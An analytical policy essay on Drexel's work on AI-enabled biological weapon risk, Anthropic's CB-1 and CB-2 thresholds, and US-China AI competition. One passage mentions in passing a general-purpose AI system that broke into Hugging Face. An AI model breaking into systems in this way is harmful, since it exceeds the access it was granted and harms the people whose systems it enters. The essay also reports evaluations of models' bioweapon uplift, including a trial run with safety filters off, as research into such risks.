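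Drexel and Withers also wanted regular tests of what foundation models could contribute at every stage of a weapons project, from acquiring an agent to using it. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University agreed that the present risks were low but could rise quickly. It complained that the government had given developers no guidance on which risks mattered most for national security. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that experts still saw bottlenecks in identifying threats, particularly deliberate misuse.

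The remaining proposals were technical protections for AI models, more flexible government spending on biodefence and, in the long term, possible licences for a few specialised biological design tools. Drexel and Withers would introduce licensing only if these tools began to show potentially catastrophic capabilities. This would spare most researchers the paperwork, but it relies on someone noticing the danger before the tools spread.

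### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since directly tested the worry about non-state groups in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus, and both could search the internet. One group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

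Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help in smaller ways. People who had it got further through almost every stage of the work, and on one basic task they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

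Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. This fits the sceptics' view that practical skill is a serious obstacle and that written advice is a poor way to acquire it.

The trial took place almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, at the start of the period he had named. It supports describing the effect as "marginal" for novices using mid-2025 models, but it cannot rule out a more important effect because so few people in either group finished. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

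The study also did not test a complete weapons project. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the results do not show whether anyone could have obtained the materials, which is the step that screening is supposed to block. The participants were novices, who are less able than trained scientists to spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study, but the funders had no authority over its design.

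### Anthropic's thresholds

AI models have improved a great deal since that trial. Anthropic judges its own models against two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. As *CB Threat Models* explains, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold concerns known weapons and is close to Drexel and Withers's main worry. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need.

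In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, and it later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same protections. A leading developer therefore now acts as if the danger that Drexel and Withers thought might come "soon" has arrived. But these are decisions about which safeguards to apply. They don't measure how many more novices would succeed, and they don't contradict the trial, which used models about a year older.

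Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence. The model may still be close to that threshold. In the system card for the earlier *Claude Fable 5* and the closely related Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, an effect that is hard to call marginal.

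There are also reasons to be careful with the verdict. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on exercises in which human testers saw the model fall short in judgement and original ideas. A tester who is bad at drawing out a model's abilities could make it look safer than it is. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it changed CB-2 from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to standing in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet.

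Drexel and Withers were probably right that AI would help with known weapons before new ones, as seems to be happening. Their estimate of the risk was reasonable in 2024 but now looks too low for the strongest models without safeguards. The thresholds are still weak evidence of how likely an attack is, because that also depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out, can get the materials and can evade the authorities.

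Much therefore depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same model in two forms, with extra restrictions on biology in the version for general use. Drexel and Withers had recommended this kind of protection for cloud-based AI. It works only while the developer controls access, so an open-weight model of similar ability would make it much weaker.

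## How does Drexel think the United States should compete with China on AI?

Drexel wants the United States to build as large a technical lead over China as it can and to offer other countries an attractive vision of what democracies will do with AI. In 2025 he treated the lead as the higher priority. By June 2026 he thought that a lasting lead was unlikely and that Washington was neglecting the contest over values and rules.

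### Frontier models and the alternatives

In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, Drexel and his CNAS colleague Ruby Scanlon published *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* in *Foreign Policy*, advising the incoming administration on which kinds of AI to back. They criticised President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security because they thought it was starting to stake most of American strategy on frontier models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

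Drexel and Scanlon wanted the government to speed up the development of frontier models and other uses of AI "in equal measure", so that its strategy would not depend on either of two camps being right. One camp expects frontier models to surpass human intellect if they get enough computing power. The other doubts that current methods can go that far, and thinks that narrow models, which solve problems in a single field, matter at least as much. AlphaFold, a narrow model, cut the time researchers needed to predict a protein's structure from months to minutes.

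Betting on several approaches is sensible when nobody knows which will succeed, but betting equally on each only makes sense if they look about equally promising. By late 2026 frontier models looked like the better bet, since the system that broke into Hugging Face and the models whose biological abilities worry Anthropic are all general-purpose.

China gives the United States a reason to keep pursuing other lines of AI progress. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in those areas. Drexel made a related point while he was at CNAS, saying in a press story listed on his CNAS profile that it would be "foolish to ignore" China's advances in humanoid robots. Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* (2025), a conference held after he moved there, included a panel on specialised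 AI and how Washington could "rebalance" its agenda towards such systems.

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The new one orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Three days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary assessments of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks (Fudan University, 2026). Drexel and Scanlon got the speed they wanted, but it is less clear that they also got the balance they wanted.

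### The four domains of *Promethean Rivalry*

Drexel set out his views on the competition most fully in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry*, published on 22 April 2025. He probably left CNAS around then. He was still a fellow in March, when he contributed to advice on Trump's AI Action Plan by Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), but CNAS called him a former fellow in its notice for a 29 April panel on *Promethean Rivalry*.

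The title refers to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Drexel uses "Promethean" for technologies that change the basic conditions of human life, an idea he takes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Nuclear weapons made it possible for humanity to destroy itself, and space flight made it possible to leave the Earth. He argues that the symbolism of these technologies shaped the Cold War perhaps as much as their direct military or economic effects did. Sputnik and the Moon landing each advertised a political system, though neither brought its country an immediate military or economic benefit.

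Drexel expects AI to have the same kind of influence in four areas. He rates how much the United States and China can shape each one and how likely they are to cooperate on it.

| Domain | Main issues | Position of the United States | Influence of the two powers | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, human judgement in war | Its most coherent approach | Medium | Low |
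| State power | Surveillance, censorship, digital government | A major weakness | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection, military biotechnology | An early start, but no settled policy | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in dangerous fields, loss of control | Active diplomacy with a counterproductive emphasis | Medium | Medium-low |

The United States holds that people should exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of AI in war. Drexel thinks this position is worth defending, though he sees hard questions about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks international law and how automated violence affects soldiers. He rates the superpowers' influence as only medium because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield.

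His worries about state power go back to his work on surveillance in Xinjiang. The Chinese government is an enormous customer for companies that make techno-authoritarian tools, which help a state watch and control its people. These companies also sell abroad through the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure projects. Techno-democracy, Drexel's term for using technology to strengthen democratic government, has no customer of that size. American companies often go along with techno-authoritarianism when they work abroad, and some actively support it.

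AI is making it easier to understand and alter genomes. Scientists have usually done more than governments to set norms in bioethics, so diplomats have little to build on. Drexel thinks the United States and China could set standards for everyone because they are ahead, but that standards will fall if the two don't coordinate. He accuses China of "grotesque genetic research" and says its values differ fundamentally from America's.

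He also says the report is descriptive and does not advocate any ethical stance. This is hard to reconcile with his preference for American leadership, which depends on American values being better. He would have done better to defend that view openly.

Drexel moved away from the emphasis *Catalyzing Crisis* had placed on catastrophic risks. He still took these risks seriously and still thought China's weak safety culture was probably the greatest of them. But he had come to believe that American leaders were alienating developing countries by talking about human extinction. Some of these countries suspect that safety rules will stop them from making full use of AI, much as countries without nuclear weapons distrusted those that had them. China encourages this suspicion. Drexel therefore suggested that getting American AI into wide use before Chinese AI might do more for safety than limited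 agreements with Beijing.

This depends on American systems being safer, and not every American developer's systems are. Selling AI faster also puts it sooner into hospitals, banks and power grids that may not be ready for it.

### The case for "decisive technical superiority"

Drexel's main argument has four steps:

1. The problems in these domains are so serious that the superpowers need to cooperate.
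2. China is unlikely to cooperate in any meaningful way.
3. If the two countries are nearly equal and do not cooperate, their competition will drag down standards on some of the most important questions about technology.
4. The United States should therefore extend its lead as far as possible, so that it can shape those standards itself.

In the CNAS press release (2025), Drexel warned that "even near-equal AI capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous". He expected safety advocates to object that a race for supremacy makes developers less careful. He answered that the race had already begun and that there were "no better feasible alternatives".

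The third step is the weakest, and the Cold War is poor support for it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up, and flew a joint space mission three years later. Near-equality can make agreement easier because neither side expects to win by holding out. Drexel could reply that China is less willing to make deals than the Soviets were. If so, that unwillingness is the main problem, and an American lead would not obviously change it.

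The conclusion also fits some domains better than others. A country that is far ahead in military AI can keep people in charge of its weapons even if this slows the weapons down. But China watches its citizens to keep the Communist Party in power, and it would presumably do so whether the United States was six months ahead or six years. A wider lead could even make AI less safe if Drexel and Kelley were right that countries that are behind act recklessly.

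A more basic disagreement is whether China is running the race that Americans describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites evidence that the usual story misrepresents China's priorities, and argues that this story damages international cooperation. If so, the second step is partly self-fulfilling, because an American drive for supremacy gives Beijing another reason to refuse to cooperate. This criticism doesn't address Drexel's concerns about surveillance, which are based on what the Chinese state already does.

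### A council, a fund and a friendlier message

Drexel's first recommendation is to widen the American lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions. He asks officials to be realistic about talks with China without giving up on diplomacy. He wants more work on norms for military AI and for AI in nuclear command, quieter work on AI safety, and a new political declaration on the responsible use of AI in biotechnology. He thinks that in public, the United States should talk more about how AI could improve people's lives and less about its risks.

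Two of his proposals would create new institutions. A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence would consider the most basic questions that AI raises for open societies and write an ambitious plan for using AI to strengthen American democracy. A techno-democracy innovation fund, run with like-minded countries, would match 15% of what China is estimated to spend each year on techno-authoritarian procurement. If China spent $20 billion a year, for example, the fund would need $3 billion a year.

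The fund is a good response to the problem Drexel identified because it would give companies a reason to build democratic tools. The formula is less convincing because it ties the budget to what an autocracy spends on control, which outsiders can only estimate, rather than to what democracies need. The council would probably have to come first, since someone must decide what counts as techno-democracy before a fund can pay for it.

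In the Washington Examiner article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called the report "groundbreaking" for looking beyond the usual military and economic questions. He agreed that direct cooperation with China on catastrophic risks, autonomous weapons and genetic engineering had been an illusion. He wanted to go further in recruiting talent, by offering Chinese AI researchers a "defector's visa."

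Laye was less enthusiastic about new ethical bodies and a global statement on genetic engineering, and thought existing agencies could do more. He did not examine whether near-equality would start a race to the bottom. His review shows that Drexel's case for American superiority could appeal to a reader with little interest in the institutions meant to give that superiority a moral purpose. Drexel took up that problem the following year.

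### Three models of competition

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, an essay published in AI Frontiers on 30 June 2026, Drexel asked how the rivalry would determine which values AI spreads. He thought American leaders usually assumed one of three answers without saying so.

**Breakaway tech dominance** is the idea that whoever masters AI first will gain such an advantage that its institutions and values will spread too, as Britain's did after the Industrial Revolution. On this view, Washington only has to move faster than China and doesn't need a separate effort to promote American values.

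**Encoded values** are the ethics that designers build into a technology, on purpose or not. The internet's creators valued freedom, so they gave it open protocols and no central control. China requires its AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". On this view, the United States needs a clear idea of democratic AI and the will to spread it.

**Emergent control regimes** are the rules and institutions that rivals develop over time to manage a dangerous technology. Drexel's main example is nuclear weapons. Nobody in 1945 could have predicted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test-ban agreements or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but both superpowers came to see that limiting the spread of the bomb was in their interest.

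Drexel thinks each model may hold for some parts of AI, but that Washington gives dominance far too much attention. He doubts that either country will achieve it for long, for two main reasons. First, a country would need a breakthrough that rivals could not soon match, such as an AI system that improves itself faster than people could. He thought this unlikely and wrote that even many optimistic researchers had become sceptical. Second, the competition was too close, because Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by only months and spent a fraction of the money. He also noted that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just four years.

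In Drexel's view, even a large lead in AI might not spread American values. China turned the internet into a tool of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. He argues that American AI may itself be weakening democracy through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and the promotion of extreme content. He also feared "a world awash in cheap, authoritarian AI" that outsells slightly better American products.

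He is less reliable on what American developers have done about values. He gives Anthropic's "constitutional AI" as the clearest attempt to align AI with democratic principles and says it aims to evoke the US Constitution, but the "constitution" is a set of written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Because it is a deliberate attempt to encode values, it suits Drexel's purpose better than he makes it sound, but the company chose those values itself rather than through a democratic process.

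On diplomacy, Drexel dismisses well-meaning statements and most of the unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. He wants controls that are politically possible and also help the United States. His example is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the ground for the IAEA, made the United States look like the responsible superpower, and pushed the Soviets into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries. Drexel sees similar opportunities in autonomous weapons, human gene editing and the use of AI in high-risk industries.

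This would make rules a way to compete as well as to reduce danger. It is a realistic account of why governments sign agreements, but announcing it could lead Chinese officials to think that an American proposal is mainly designed to embarrass or bankrupt them, which would give them good reason to reject it.

### A change of weight, with one reversal

Much of the 2026 essay was already in *Promethean Rivalry*. In that earlier report, Drexel warned that "narrowly focusing on technical superiority" would waste diplomatic opportunities. He also noted that America's nuclear advantage was short-lived, that American companies were helping to build authoritarian technology, and that the United States lacked a vision for democratic AI.

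Drexel also kept his proposal for a council, though he now said that Congress could set it up instead. He compared it to President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which brought together people with different views and published influential reports. He still wanted to restrict American companies' work for China, and he gave more attention to India as a partner that could help offer affordable AI to developing countries.

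Drexel became somewhat more hopeful about international controls. In 2025 he rated the chances of cooperation on autonomous weapons and genetic engineering as low, but a year later he named them as areas where international rules might plausibly emerge. The two views differ in emphasis, but they are compatible if the rules take decades and begin without China, as the American-led declaration on military AI did.

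Drexel did reverse his position on America's lead in AI. In 2025 he wrote that America's ability to shape AI "hinges on" extending its advantage as far as possible. In 2026 he wrote that the United States could not rely on technological dominance, because it probably would not last. He never suggested slowing down, and he still called the Manhattan Project indispensable. But if the two countries are likely to stay within months of each other, they are in the near-equal position he had called hazardous, a warning he does not return to in the 2026 essay. Either near-equality is less dangerous than he thought in 2025, or he needs to explain how his new strategy would prevent a race to the bottom without a decisive lead.

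### The two arguments in late 2026

The evidence against Drexel's doubts about a runaway lead is stronger than it was in June. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

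This makes researchers' scepticism a weak reason to dismiss a takeoff, although it is not itself the takeoff that Drexel dismissed. It also means that American developers could pull further ahead in ability even while their lead in months stays the same. If the leader is improving twice as fast, a rival six months behind is twice as far behind in ability as it would have been at the earlier pace.

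Whether they do will depend partly on how much of the same speed-up Chinese laboratories can get. These laboratories can use AI in their own research, and they have been good at adapting other people's work. Drexel may therefore still be right that no lead will last, but he would need to base his argument on how quickly followers can copy a leader that is using AI to improve AI.

Drexel's fear of cheap Chinese models may also need revising. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Ending free downloads would remove one of the easiest ways for these models to spread. Chinese companies could still sell cheap access to them, and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

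China's advantage in putting AI to use is also uncertain. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast recorded in October, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics distinguishes the race for frontier capabilities from the races to spread AI at home and abroad. He doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. Drexel is mostly worried about the race abroad, particularly in developing countries, where he thinks China benefits from low prices and from facing similar development problems.

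Diplomacy has gone further than Drexel's low expectations suggested. The United States and China now have a formal AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about emergencies. Brookings discussed both in an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, on 23 November 2026. Drexel had rated the chances of progress highest in this domain, though still only "medium-low".

A channel for sharing information does not yet refute Drexel's doubts about substantive progress, because it does not limit what either country builds. It could still help in the kind of cross-border accident that he and Kelley feared, but only if Chinese officials reported bad news promptly, which both men doubted. The first serious incident will be a much better test of the channel than the meetings that set it up.
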